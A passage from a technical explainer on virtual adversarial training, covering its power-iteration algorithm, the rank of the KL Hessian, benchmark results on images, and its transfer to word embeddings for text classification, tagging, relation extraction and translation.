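because ∇D(0) is zero. The group used ξ = 10⁻⁶ in 2017. Power iteration rescales the vector anyway, so even the division by ξ is unnecessary. In effect, the method moves a tiny distance in a random direction, to where the gradient is no longer zero, and reads the gradient there.

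### The algorithm and its cost

For each batch of examples, VAT does the following:

1. Compute the classifier's output p on the clean input x, and treat it as a constant from here on.
2. Draw a random unit vector d.
3. Compute g, the gradient of KL(p ‖ p(y | x + r; θ)) with respect to r, at r = ξd.
4. Replace d with g/‖g‖. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for K power iterations in all.
5. Set r = εd.
6. Compute the gradient of KL(p ‖ p(y | x + r; θ)) with respect to the weights, treating r as a constant.
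7. Multiply this gradient by α, add the gradient of the ordinary loss on the labelled examples, and update the weights.

VAT needs one backpropagation for each of its K power iterations, one for the penalty's weight gradient and one for the ordinary loss, or K + 2 in total. With K = 1, it takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training, while adversarial training with a single gradient step takes about twice as much.

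Steps 1 and 6 treat p and r as constants even though both depend on the weights. In 2015 Miyato and colleagues tried including r's dependence on the weights, but its derivative was very volatile and the regularisation stopped working well. Leaving it out gave lower test error and a smoother classifier, which is the purpose of the penalty. Little should be lost by leaving it out, because if r is exactly the worst perturbation in the budget, shifting it slightly along the edge of the budget doesn't change D to first order, so the missing term is zero.

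Holding the clean prediction p constant lowered test error further. Training can then reduce the divergence only by changing the perturbed prediction, not by moving the clean prediction towards it.

### Most directions do nothing

The Hessian has a simple structure that helps to explain why a single power iteration can be enough. A classifier with C classes usually computes C scores, called logits, and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σexp(zⱼ). Suppose the perturbation changes the logits from z to z + δ. Substituting the softmax into the KL divergence gives

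D = log Σexp(zᵢ + δᵢ) − log Σexp(zᵢ) − Σpᵢδᵢ.

The first-order terms cancel, and the second-order part is

½[Σpᵢδᵢ² − (Σpᵢδᵢ)²] = ½δᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)δ,

where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The expression in square brackets is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the classifier's probabilities. For a small r, the logit changes are δ ≈ Jr, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input. Therefore

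H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so the middle matrix sends the vector (1, 1, …, 1) to zero. The rank of that matrix, which is the number of independent directions in its output, is therefore at most C − 1. Multiplying by J cannot raise the rank, so H has at most C − 1 eigenvalues above zero. *Model-centric Data Manifold* (2021) gives this bound, and Tron, Fioresi and colleagues (2024) prove it in *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds*, which calls H the "data information matrix".

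For a CIFAR-10 image, then, at most nine of the 3,072 independent directions change the output to second order. *The Geometry of Manifold Learning* (Novelli, Tron and colleagues, 2026) calls the rest "noise directions". Moving an MNIST digit along them makes it visibly noisier, but the classifier keeps giving its original answer with high probability.

Nearly all of a random starting vector d lies in these useless directions, and multiplying by H once removes that part. The result is a mixture of at most nine eigenvectors, weighted towards the dominant one. In a task with two classes, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, only one eigenvector remains, so a single power iteration finds the worst direction exactly, as far as the second-order approximation holds.

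More iterations didn't help when Miyato and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. Test errors were 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25% for K = 1, 2 and 4. They concluded that λ₁ must be far larger than λ₂ in their networks, and warned that this might not hold for other models or data. Given the rank bound, the gap may not need to be so large, because even an imperfect mixture of the nine eigenvectors is far more damaging than noise.

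### A worked example with two classes

Consider a logistic regression with weights θ = (3, 4), at an input where it gives the first class a probability of 0.8. Its Hessian is

H = p(1 − p)θθᵀ = 0.16 × θθᵀ,

with rows (1.44, 1.92) and (1.92, 2.56). Starting from d = (1, 0), one multiplication gives (1.44, 1.92), and rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8). This is the direction of θ and the only eigenvector that matters. Its eigenvalue is 0.16 × 25 = 4. With ε = 0.1, the perturbation is r = (0.06, 0.08) and the predicted divergence is ½ × 0.01 × 4 = 0.020.

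The exact divergence depends on the sign of r, which the second-order approximation ignores:

| Perturbation | New probability of the first class | Exact KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| (0.06, 0.08) | 0.868 | 0.0180 |
| (−0.06, −0.08) | 0.708 | 0.0220 |

Lowering the classifier's confidence changes its output more than raising it by the same step. But u and −u are both eigenvectors of H, so the random start determines which one is used: d = (1, 0) leads to the weaker perturbation and d = (−1, 0) to the stronger one. Adversarial training with labels avoids this ambiguity because it always lowers the probability of the correct class. The difference matters less for smaller budgets. Each exact value here is about 10% away from the estimate, and at ε = 0.01 it would be about 1% away.

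Because of the factor p(1 − p), the penalty is largest at the decision boundary. With the same weights, λ₁ is 6.25 where p = 0.5 and about 0.25 where p = 0.99, so an unlabelled example on the boundary contributes about 25 times as much to the penalty as one with p = 0.99.

### The largest eigenvalue or the sum

Random perturbation training is the natural control for VAT. It skips the power iteration and penalises the divergence for a random r of length ε. In an input with n entries, a random vector of this length has an average squared component of ε²/n along each eigenvector. The average penalty is therefore

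½ε²(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)/n.

Random perturbation training penalises the sum of the eigenvalues, whereas VAT penalises only the largest. Suppose one classifier has eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1 at some input, and another has 2, 2 and 2. Random perturbation training penalises the two equally, but VAT penalises the first twice as heavily because that classifier is especially sensitive in one direction.

At most C − 1 eigenvalues are above zero, so λ₁ is at least the sum of the eigenvalues divided by C − 1, while the average for a random perturbation uses the same sum divided by n. The worst perturbation therefore causes at least n/(C − 1) times the average divergence of a random one of the same length. This ratio is at least 87 for MNIST and 341 for CIFAR-10. A random perturbation of an MNIST digit would have to be at least nine times as long to have the same average effect, so comparisons between the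 two methods are only fair if the random perturbations can be much larger.

The first experiments may not have allowed random perturbations to be long enough for a fair comparison. In 2015 the group trained small networks on two artificial two-class problems, Moons and Circles, with 16 training points in 100 dimensions. Only adversarial training and VAT produced sensible boundaries on both, while random perturbations succeeded on Moons but not on Circles. But with two classes and 100 dimensions, a random perturbation needs to be ten times as long as a VAT perturbation to have the same average effect, and the search limited it to twice VAT's maximum length. The 2017 search on MNIST allowed a larger ratio, with random perturbations of up to 50 and VAT perturbations of up to 5.

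With two classes, the largest eigenvalue equals the sum of all the eigenvalues, so to second order the two methods penalise the same quantity and differ only in scale and in how noisy the training is. Any further advantage of using the worst direction must come from perturbations too large for the second-order approximation to be accurate.

Miyato and colleagues tested how much of VAT's advantage over random perturbation training came from less noisy gradients. Relative to its average, the gradient of the random penalty varied up to three times as much as VAT's on MNIST. To compensate, they averaged the gradients from nine random perturbations in each update, which cuts this variation by a factor of three, and they also tuned α. Random perturbation training still did worse than VAT with α = 1, so reduced noise can't be the whole explanation. The choice of direction also seems to matter on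 this ten-class problem.

*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information Matrix* (Shen, Zhang and Peng, 2019) penalises the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues in order to reduce the largest one, which can never exceed the sum.

### Results on images

On MNIST with all 60,000 labels, a plain network with four hidden layers had a test error of 1.11%. Random perturbation training reduced this to 0.84%, adversarial training with a Euclidean budget to 0.71%, and VAT to 0.64%. These are averages over ten runs. VAT's lead over adversarial training is only seven images in 10,000, but it did at least as well without using labels to choose its perturbations. A ladder network, a more complicated design that also learns to remove noise from its hidden layers, did better still, with 0.57%.

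The 2017 paper compares VAT with random perturbations on several other tasks. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset and number of labels | Error with random perturbations | Error with VAT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| MNIST, 1,000 | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| MNIST, 100 | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 18.56% | 14.87% |

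The CIFAR-10 and SVHN results with few labels come from the smaller of the paper's two convolutional networks. VAT did better in every comparison, by a huge margin with 100 MNIST labels and by a modest one with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels. The choice of network mattered more in that last case, where dropout alone gave 6.67% error and a much deeper 190-layer DenseNet had already reached 3.46%.

The perturbations that worked best were sometimes large. On CIFAR-10, the ε with the lowest validation error produced images that the group describes as "on the verge of total corruption". At that size, the second-order approximation gives only a rough estimate of the worst perturbation. Such perturbations are also much larger than an attacker could use unnoticed, which fits VAT's purpose as a regulariser. The group found that VAT-trained networks made fewer mistakes on virtual adversarial examples,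 including examples computed from a network trained without VAT. But they did not test multi-step attacks, and FGSM-trained networks had looked similarly robust until researchers tried such attacks on them.

A variant of VAT adds entropy minimisation, an older technique for learning from unlabelled data. It penalises the entropy of the prediction, −Σpᵢ log pᵢ, which is 0.693 for (0.5, 0.5) and 0.325 for (0.9, 0.1), so it pushes the classifier towards confident predictions. This complements VAT's own penalty, which is lowest for a classifier that makes the same uncertain prediction for every input. Only the labelled examples prevent this in VAT alone, whereas entropy minimisation also penalises uncertain predictions on unlabelled examples.

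On the larger network, adding the second penalty to VAT lowered the CIFAR-10 error with 4,000 labels from 14.18% to 13.15%, and the SVHN error with 1,000 labels from 5.77% to 4.28%. Training on shifted and flipped CIFAR-10 images lowered the error further, to 11.36% with VAT alone and 10.55% with both penalties. The best earlier result listed in the paper was 11.29%, from a method that also rotated, stretched and sheared the images.

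### How much did the unlabelled images help?

Results like these are hard to compare across papers because each group uses its own network, training schedule and amount of tuning. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) tried to remove those differences by testing several methods on the same network, a Wide ResNet, with 1,000 tuning trials each. They gave training on labels alone the same number of trials.

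| Method | CIFAR-10 error, 4,000 labels | SVHN error, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 20.26% | 12.83% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 17.78% | 7.62% |
| Π-model | 16.37% | 7.19% |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87% | 5.65% |
| VAT | 13.86% | 5.63% |
| VAT with entropy minimisation | 13.13% | 5.35% |

Pseudo-labelling trains the network on its own confident predictions. The Π-model penalises differences between the network's outputs on two noisy passes of the same image, and Mean Teacher compares the network's output with that of a copy whose weights are a running average of the network's own. VAT outperformed all three, clearly on CIFAR-10 but by a negligible margin over Mean Teacher on SVHN.

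But unlabelled images helped less than earlier papers had suggested. The original report on the Π-model gave an error rate of 34.85% with labels alone and 12.36% with the method. Part of that gain came from a poorly tuned baseline. With equal tuning, the method reduced the error rate from 20.26% to 16.37%.

Oliver and colleagues also found ways to match VAT without any unlabelled images. A larger, heavily regularised network trained on the 4,000 labels alone had an error of 13.4%. They point out that this is not a like-for-like comparison, but it shows how much depends on the choice of network. They also trained the same Wide ResNet on ImageNet and then fine-tuned it on the 4,000 labels. Its error was 12.09%, or 12.91% when they left out the ImageNet classes that resembled those in CIFAR-10. The same approach failed on SVHN, presumably because house numbers don't look much like ImageNet photographs.

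In one experiment, adding unlabelled images made results worse when enough of them came from classes outside the task. The task was to distinguish six kinds of animal, and the unlabelled images came from four CIFAR-10 classes, some of which were not among the six. The team did not retune the methods for this test, so better settings might reduce the harm. Still, unlabelled data in practice often contains examples that belong to none of the classes.

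Researchers usually hide most of a dataset's labels but keep a large labelled validation set for choosing settings such as ε. For SVHN, this set has about 7,000 images, seven times as many as the labelled training set. The MNIST experiment with 100 labels used 1,000 labelled images for validation. Someone with only as many labels as these training sets could not choose ε this way. By a standard statistical bound, estimating an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 examples, and many of the differences between methods are no larger than one point.

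### What replaced VAT for images

The methods that overtook VAT use large changes that people already know to be harmless. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (2019) introduced one of these methods, UDA, which penalises a network for changing its prediction when an image is distorted in this way. The paper reports CIFAR-10 errors for VAT of 11.05% with the most labels tested and 36.03% with the fewest.

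Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) simplified the approach in *FixMatch*. Their method shifts or flips an unlabelled image slightly and records the network's prediction. If the most likely class has a probability of at least 0.95, that class becomes the label for a heavily distorted version of the same image. The distortions include rotations, colour changes and blanked-out squares. On CIFAR-10, FixMatch had an error of 4.26% with 4,000 labels and 11.39% with only 40. Its error with 40 labels was lower than the best result that Oliver's group had obtained on the same architecture with 4,000.

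Sohn and colleagues tested how much FixMatch depends on its heavy distortions by replacing them with VAT's perturbations. With 250 labels, the error rose from 5.07% to 32.26%, not far below the 36.03% of VAT alone. Most of the advantage therefore came from knowing which large changes leave an image's meaning intact, which a search for the worst small change can't reveal. According to *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024), UDA needs a distortion strategy that suits the data, whereas VAT assumes only that every point within a small distance of an example shares its label. VAT requires an extra gradient computation, but it is more attractive for data where nobody has a reliable list of harmless distortions.

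Pretraining has changed the comparison again. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested 14 methods in *USB*, a benchmark that starts from pretrained networks. They left out CIFAR-10 because the best methods already performed almost as well as training with all the labels. VAT ranked twelfth on the image tasks, with an average error of 34.55%, compared with 26.43% for the leading method. It lowered the error on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels from 26.08% to 21.29%, but raised it from 47.02% to 52.03% on STL-10, another set of object photographs, with 20 labels. Without pretraining, VAT barely converged on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels.

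Image researchers now use VAT mostly as a baseline, as in *RegMixMatch* (2024). Even its successors face the objection that Oliver's group raised. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested FixMatch and three newer methods, starting from large pretrained image networks such as CLIP and DINOv2. Fine-tuning on the few labelled images alone often did as well as these methods. They got better results by fine-tuning several networks in different ways, combining their predictions into labels for the unlabelled images, and training one network on those labels. Work on adapting such networks with noisy labels continued in 2026, for example in *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation*.

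## How were the methods moved from pixels to word embeddings?

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) kept both methods almost unchanged, but added the perturbation to a text's word embeddings instead of an image's pixels. To make this work, they had to give the embeddings sensible positions before adversarial training began and prevent the network from making the embeddings so large that the perturbation became insignificant.

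The network was a small recurrent one, a type that pretrained transformers have since replaced for this kind of task, so its error rates are now only of historical interest. The comparisons between methods are still informative because everything else about the network stayed the same.

### The classifier and its pretraining

The classifier is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a text one word at a time. It keeps a running summary of the text, here a vector of 1,024 numbers, and updates it at every word. Gates control how much of the old summary is kept. Each text ends with a marker that has its own embedding. The LSTM's output at the marker passes through a hidden layer, with 30 units for film reviews, and a softmax turns the result into a probability for each class.

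An LSTM trained from scratch does badly on long texts. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) got an error of 13.50% on IMDB, a collection of film reviews, even after careful tuning, and training broke down when they made the network larger. They solved this by pretraining the LSTM on unlabeled text. One version was pretrained as a language model, to predict the next word, and had an error of 7.64% after training on the labels, according to the paper's results table (the text gives 8.98%). Another was pretrained to read a whole review and then reproduce it, and had an error of 7.24%.

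Miyato and colleagues used the language-model version. They trained it for 100,000 steps on the labelled and unlabelled reviews, then copied its embeddings and LSTM weights into the classifier. VAT therefore uses the unlabelled reviews twice, for pretraining and for its penalty. Going by Dai and Le's table, pretraining lowered the error by nearly six points, about four times the further reduction from the best perturbations.

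Pretraining also makes the perturbations more meaningful. A language model places words with similar uses close together, so a small perturbation moves a word's embedding towards related words. If the embeddings were placed randomly, their neighbours would be arbitrary. Miyato and colleagues explain on their conference poster that perturbations of pretrained embeddings can be understood as perturbations of "semantics".

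### Perturbing a whole review at once

For a text of T words, the method joins the embeddings end to end into one long vector:

s = [v̄⁽¹⁾, v̄⁽²⁾, …, v̄⁽ᵀ⁾].

The bars mean that the embeddings are normalised, as described below. The input s replaces the image x in the earlier formulas. For an average IMDB review, it has 239 × 256 = 61,184 entries.

Adversarial training takes the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label with respect to s, and steps against it:

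g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s; θ), r = −ε · g/‖g‖.

The formula has a minus sign because it uses the log-probability instead of the loss. Lowering the log-probability raises the loss, so r is the fast gradient method's step. The training objective adds the ordinary loss and the loss at s + r with equal weight.

VAT draws a small random vector d with as many entries as s, and computes

g = ∇_d KL( p(y | s; θ) ‖ p(y | s + d; θ) ), r = ε · g/‖g‖.

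This is VAT's usual single power iteration, and the penalty then compares the predictions at s and s + r.

Both formulas use the Euclidean step rather than the sign step of FGSM. The budget ε applies to the whole review, and each word moves a distance proportional to the length of the gradient at that word. Suppose the gradients in a three-word text have lengths of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. With ε = 5, the words move by 0.68, 4.76 and 1.36, so the middle word moves the farthest. A sign step would move all three words equally far, including words that hardly affect the answer.

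### Closing an escape route

Limiting the length of r has little effect if the network can change the scale of the embeddings. If it multiplied every embedding by 100 and divided the weights applied to them by 100, its predictions on clean text would stay the same, but a perturbation of length 5 would have a hundredth of its former effect. The adversarial loss would fall even though the classifier had learned nothing new about reviews. The image networks of 2014 could reduce the effect of perturbations in the same way by scaling up their unbounded hidden layers.

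Miyato and colleagues blocked it by normalising the embeddings. If vₖ is the embedding of word k and fₖ is the word's frequency in the training texts, the network uses

v̄ₖ = (vₖ − E(v)) / √Var(v), where E(v) = Σ fⱼvⱼ and Var(v) = Σ fⱼ(vⱼ − E(v))².

These operations apply to each entry of the vector separately. Multiplying every embedding by 100 now multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 100, so the factors cancel.

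Weighting by word frequency makes the averages describe running text instead of a list of the vocabulary. For example, in a language with only two words, "the" might make up 90% of the text and "superb" 10%, with values of 1 and 3 in one entry of their embeddings. The weighted mean is then 1.2 and the standard deviation 0.6, so the normalised values are −0.33 and 3. With equal weights, they would be −1 and 1.

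Rare words can have much larger normalised embeddings than common ones. A word with frequency f can have a normalised entry as large as √((1 − f)/f), which is 3 for "superb" in the example and about 100 for a word that occurs once in 10,000. The normalisation fixes the typical size of the embeddings in a text, but in principle a network could still protect a rare, informative word from the perturbation by moving its embedding far from the rest.

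Normalisation does not explain the gains that follow. Without perturbations, it raised the error slightly, from 7.33% to 7.39% on IMDB and from 0.87% to 0.90% on DBpedia, a collection of Wikipedia pages.

### How far does each word move?

Normalisation also makes the budget comparable with the typical length of an embedding. Each of the 256 entries has a variance of 1 over the training text, so the average squared length of a word's embedding is 256, and a typical length is about √256 = 16.

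Miyato and colleagues tuned ε separately for each method. The best value differed between adversarial training and VAT on IMDB, but 5 worked very well for both. If a perturbation of length 5 is spread evenly over 239 words, each word moves by

5/√239 ≈ 0.32,

or 2% of 16. This even spread is what a sign step of the same total length would produce. The actual step is uneven. If ten words took the whole perturbation in equal parts, each would move by 1.58, or 10% of its length, and if a single word took all of it, that word would move by 31%.

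Because ε is the same for every text, word embeddings move further in short texts. If the perturbation is spread evenly over a 20-word review, each word's embedding moves by 1.12, or 7% of its length. Tuning ε on a validation set finds a compromise between long and short texts.

### Results on film reviews

The baseline in the IMDB experiments used pretraining, normalisation and dropout on the embeddings, but no perturbations. The two control experiments used Gaussian noise of a set length instead of adversarial perturbations.

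| Training method | IMDB test error |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.39% |
| Random noise, labelled reviews | 7.20% |
| Random noise, all reviews | 6.78% |
| Adversarial training | 6.21% |
| VAT | 5.91% |
| Adversarial training and VAT | 6.09% |

VAT lowered the error by 1.48 points to 5.91%, misclassifying 370 fewer of the 25,000 test reviews. This roughly matched the best earlier result, 5.94%, which came from a more complicated system that read each review in both directions and used embeddings from two other pretrained networks. Adding a second LSTM to the VAT classifier to read the review backwards left the error at 5.91%.

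In the noise controls, perturbing all the reviews without searching for a direction lowered the error by 0.61 points, about two fifths of VAT's gain. The rest of VAT's gain seems to depend on the direction. Replacing noise with adversarial perturbations lowered the error by 0.99 points on labelled reviews and by 0.87 on all reviews. Chance alone can shift an error rate by about 0.16 points on a test set of this size, so these two gaps are convincing. The 0.19 points gained from noise on labelled reviews and the 0.18 points between VAT alone and the two methods together are too small to be convincing.

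Miyato and colleagues say noise is weak because a random vector in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient. With 61,184 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the two is typically about 0.004. To first order, a random step therefore changes the loss about 0.4% as much as an adversarial step of the same length, and it lowers the loss as often as it raises it. This explains why noise did worse, but it also makes it surprising that noise achieved two fifths of the gain. Either the noise vectors were much longer than 5, or noise helps in some way that the slope of the loss does not capture.

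The learning curves suggest that the unlabelled reviews helped VAT avoid overfitting. Both adversarial training and VAT reached a lower loss on the test reviews than the baseline. With adversarial training, however, this loss later rose, and so did the loss on adversarially perturbed test reviews. The classifier had overfitted even in resisting perturbations, because it was trained to do so only on the 25,000 labelled reviews. VAT kept both losses low.

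### Other collections, and one failure

The group tested the methods on four more datasets: Amazon reviews of electronics (Elec), Reuters news stories in 55 topics (RCV1), Wikipedia pages in 14 categories (DBpedia), and snippets from film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes).

| Collection | Unlabelled texts per labelled text | Baseline | Adversarial | VAT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elec | 8 | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% | 5.40% |
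| RCV1 | 43 | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% | 6.97% |
| DBpedia | 0 | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% | not listed |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 824 | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% | 16.6% |

Combining both methods gave the best results published up to then on Elec and RCV1. A bidirectional LSTM lowered the RCV1 error further, to 6.68%, probably because some news stories are very long and also reading them backward puts their opening words closer to the output.

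DBpedia has 560,000 labelled pages and no unlabelled ones, so it tests the methods as pure regularisers. The gains there are small in absolute terms, since the baseline was wrong on fewer than one page in a hundred. Random noise gave an error of 0.85%, a little over a third of the way from the baseline to VAT. The gains may also be fragile. When *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) reran the two methods, adversarial training had an error of 0.92% and VAT 0.91%, both slightly worse than the original baseline. On another task, where a higher score is better, the same paper reported 42.28 for adversarial training and 41.81 for VAT, a clearer advantage over random perturbations, which scored 39.90.

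The one failure was on Rotten Tomatoes, where VAT alone raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. The difference amounts to only about 13 of the 1,066 snippets in each test set, but the figures are averages over five random splits of the data.

Miyato and colleagues suspect that the labelled examples were too few and too short, at 9,596 texts averaging 20 words. The unlabelled texts came from a set of 7.9 million Amazon film reviews, of which they used only those with fewer than 25 words. They think the penalty on unlabelled texts overwhelmed the ordinary loss, and the classifier learned to give stable answers at the expense of correct ones. In their poster, they add that this could spread wrong labels, because if the classifier misjudges a review, the penalty teaches it to misjudge nearby inputs in the same way.

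The explanation fits the rest of the table. Adding the adversarial loss, which uses the labels, reduced the error to 16.6%. VAT's benefit also shrank as the ratio of unlabelled to labelled texts rose. It reduced the baseline's errors by 20% on IMDB, which has two unlabelled reviews for each labelled one, by 11% on Elec and by 5% on RCV1, but increased them by 7% on Rotten Tomatoes. However, the collections differ in many other ways, and because the penalty is an average, more unlabelled texts do not automatically give it more weight.

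It is puzzling that VAT did worse than the baseline's 17.9%, because its penalty vanishes as ε approaches zero, so a small enough ε should have matched the baseline. Either the group did not try values that small, or it chose the wrong value based on the validation snippets.

### "Good" and "bad" move apart

Adversarial training changes the embeddings themselves, because they are among the network's trained weights. The group compared words by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. In the baseline classifier, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", and "good" was the fourth-nearest neighbour of "bad". Training a language model tends to place the two words close together, since both are adjectives that can precede the same nouns. This closeness could cause errors in a classifier of film reviews, which has to tell them apart.

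After adversarial training, "bad" was only the 19th-nearest neighbour of "good", and after VAT it was the 21st. The distance between the two words grew from 0.361 in the baseline to 0.463 with adversarial training and 0.464 with VAT, while random noise raised it only to 0.377. "Good" dropped to 36th among the neighbours of "bad" with both methods.

The mechanism is fairly clear. If the embeddings of "good" and "bad" are close, a short step from "good" towards "bad" can turn a positive review into a negative one, and the adversarial step will go in that direction. The network can lower its loss by moving the two embeddings apart. Normalisation prevents it from doing this by enlarging all the embeddings together, so it has to rearrange them.

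VAT also separated words of different strength. The milder "good" fell from third to 15th among the nearest neighbours of "great", while the distances from "great" to its 15 nearest neighbours shrank from 0.244–0.399 to 0.159–0.331.

These examples are striking, but they cover only three words, which the group picked. Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev (2017), in *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training*, measured a related effect across a whole test set. They trained networks to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, and computed the average cosine similarity between words of the same class. Adversarial training raised it only from 0.422 to 0.424 in English and from 0.373 to 0.379 in French. The English figure rose to 0.436 with a larger perturbation budget than the one that gave the most accurate labels.

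### Why it was not meant as a defence

Miyato and colleagues said their training was not intended as a defence, because an attacker can presumably change only the words, not their embeddings. The perturbations are also small compared with the distances they report between words. If the embeddings of "good" and "bad" both have the typical length of 16, their cosine distance of 0.463 puts them 16 × √(2 × 0.463) ≈ 15.4 apart, about three times the limit on the perturbation to a whole review. Even the nearest neighbour of "great", at a cosine distance of 0.159, would be 9 away.

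On these assumptions, the perturbations used in training with ε = 5 are always smaller than the change from replacing "great" with its closest synonym. An attacker who edits words makes changes at least this large, and can make several in one review. The classifier might still classify some of these edited reviews correctly, because its predictions can stay smooth beyond the distance covered in training. But there is no particular reason to expect this from the method, and the experiments measured accuracy on ordinary, unedited reviews.

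### Part-of-speech tagging and relation extraction

The method needs only a network that takes embeddings as input and a loss with a gradient, so other researchers could adopt it easily. Yasunaga and colleagues used it for part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word a grammatical class. Their network built each word's representation from its word embedding and the embeddings of its letters, and they perturbed both kinds of embedding.

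They also dealt with the problem of text length. In place of a fixed ε they used

ε = α√D,

where D is the number of entries in the joined vector, so that α is roughly the size of the perturbation relative to the sentence's own embeddings, whatever its length. The best α was 0.01 for the English newspaper text and the Spanish collection, and 0.05 for all the others. The IMDB budget of 2% lies between the two. *Adversarial training for multi-context joint entity and relation extraction* (2018) adopted the same rule, with the same Euclidean step.

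On the English newspaper text, accuracy rose from 97.54% to 97.58%, or roughly 50 words in 130,000, a tiny gain but statistically significant according to the paper. Gains were larger in a collection covering 27 languages, where accuracy rose in every language, by about 0.25 points on average. Languages with little training data gained 0.35 points and the others 0.20, as expected of a regulariser. In French, accuracy on words that occurred one to ten times in training rose from 94.05% to 94.88%. On English words that never occurred in training, accuracy fell slightly, from 92.25% to 92.01%. The baseline had dropout but no random perturbations, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain came from perturbing in the worst direction rather than a random one.

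Relation extraction means identifying from text how two things are related, such as that a person was born in a certain city. Wu, Bamman and Russell (2017), in *Adversarial Training for Relation Extraction*, found that adversarial training significantly improved the precision of convolutional and recurrent networks on two datasets. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Empower Distantly Supervised Relation Extraction with Collaborative Adversarial Training*, later reran the method on a set of New York Times articles. Precision among the highest-ranked predictions rose from 69.3% to 73.9%, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers the whole ranking, rose only from 34.13 to 34.99. The rerun is more reliable because the version of the dataset used in 2017 had many sentences in both the training and the test data.

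Chen and colleagues also found a new use for VAT in relation extraction, which was learning from sentences with unreliable labels. The labels usually come from a database. If the database lists a person as born in a city, every sentence that mentions both is labeled as an example of that relation, even if it is about something else. Standard systems group the sentences for each pair of entities and give low weight to those that fit the label poorly, which wastes much of the data. VAT can still learn from those sentences because it doesn't use their labels.

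The researchers applied VAT to the low-weight sentences and ordinary adversarial training to the combined representation of each group of sentences. The area under the curve rose to 38.78 and precision to 79.0%. When they deleted the lowest-weight sentences, 36% of the data, the standard system's performance barely changed, but their own system's advantage fell from 4.80 points to 2.63. Roughly half of the improvement therefore depended on sentences that the standard system had ignored.

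### A simpler rival

By 2018, other ways of using unlabelled text already outperformed VAT. *Semi-Supervised Sequence Modeling with Cross-View Training* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2018) compared several of them on the same type of LSTM network. Word dropout resembles VAT but needs no gradient to construct the altered input. It replaces each word by a blank marker with 10% probability and trains the network to give the same answer as for the full sentence. ELMo adds representations from a large pretrained language model. Cross-view training, the group's own method, trains small extra modules that receive only part of a sentence to match the full network's prediction.

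The table shows the results on three of the tasks. Chunking divides sentences into phrases, and named-entity recognition finds the names of people, places and organisations. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall.

| Method | Chunking (F1) | Named entities (F1) | Part-of-speech tagging (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 95.10 | 91.16 | 97.60% |
| VAT | 95.06 | 91.75 | 97.64% |
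| Word dropout | 95.79 | 92.14 | 97.66% |
| ELMo | 96.50 | 92.24 | 97.72% |
| Cross-view training | 96.58 | 92.34 | 97.70% |

Word dropout beat VAT on all six tasks where Clark and colleagues ran both, though the margin on part-of-speech tagging was negligible. This result counts against the idea that a carefully chosen perturbation is worth the extra gradient computation. Deleting words at random is crude, but it produces variation that real text can also have, and it forces the network to rely on context. The comparison is reasonably fair to VAT, since the group started from Miyato's code and tuned the perturbation budget for each task, using values between 0.5 and 1.5.

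The same group also tested VAT on images, where it reduced the error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels from 23.61% to 13.29%. They attribute the contrast to the inputs, because continuous noise suits pixels, which are already continuous, better than it suits language. They could not get VAT to work on English–Vietnamese translation. They suggest that the training targets may have been the cause, because the network learned that task from complete translations it had generated itself rather than from probabilities.

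## How are translation models trained with perturbed embeddings?

Clark and colleagues could not get VAT to work on translation in 2018, but Sato, Suzuki and Kiyono (2019) reported clear gains in *Effective Adversarial Regularization for Neural Machine Translation*. They perturbed the embeddings of translation models for four language directions. A translation model has two sets of embeddings, so they had to decide which to perturb. The model also produces a whole sentence rather than one class, so a single gradient step estimates the worst perturbation less accurately.

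### An encoder, a decoder and two sets of embeddings

A neural translation model usually has two parts. The encoder reads the source sentence and turns it into a sequence of vectors, one for each word. The decoder writes the translation one word at a time. At each step it looks at the words written so far and at the encoder's vectors, and computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A mechanism called attention gives more weight to the source words that matter for the next word. (The "words" are often subwords, fragments that the model can combine into rare words.)

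Each part has its own embedding table. The encoder looks up an embedding eᵢ for each source word, and the decoder looks up an embedding fⱼ for the word just before position j in the translation. The loss for a sentence pair adds up the losses for the individual words:

L = −Σ log p(yⱼ | y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁, X),

where X is the source sentence and yⱼ is word j of a human translation.

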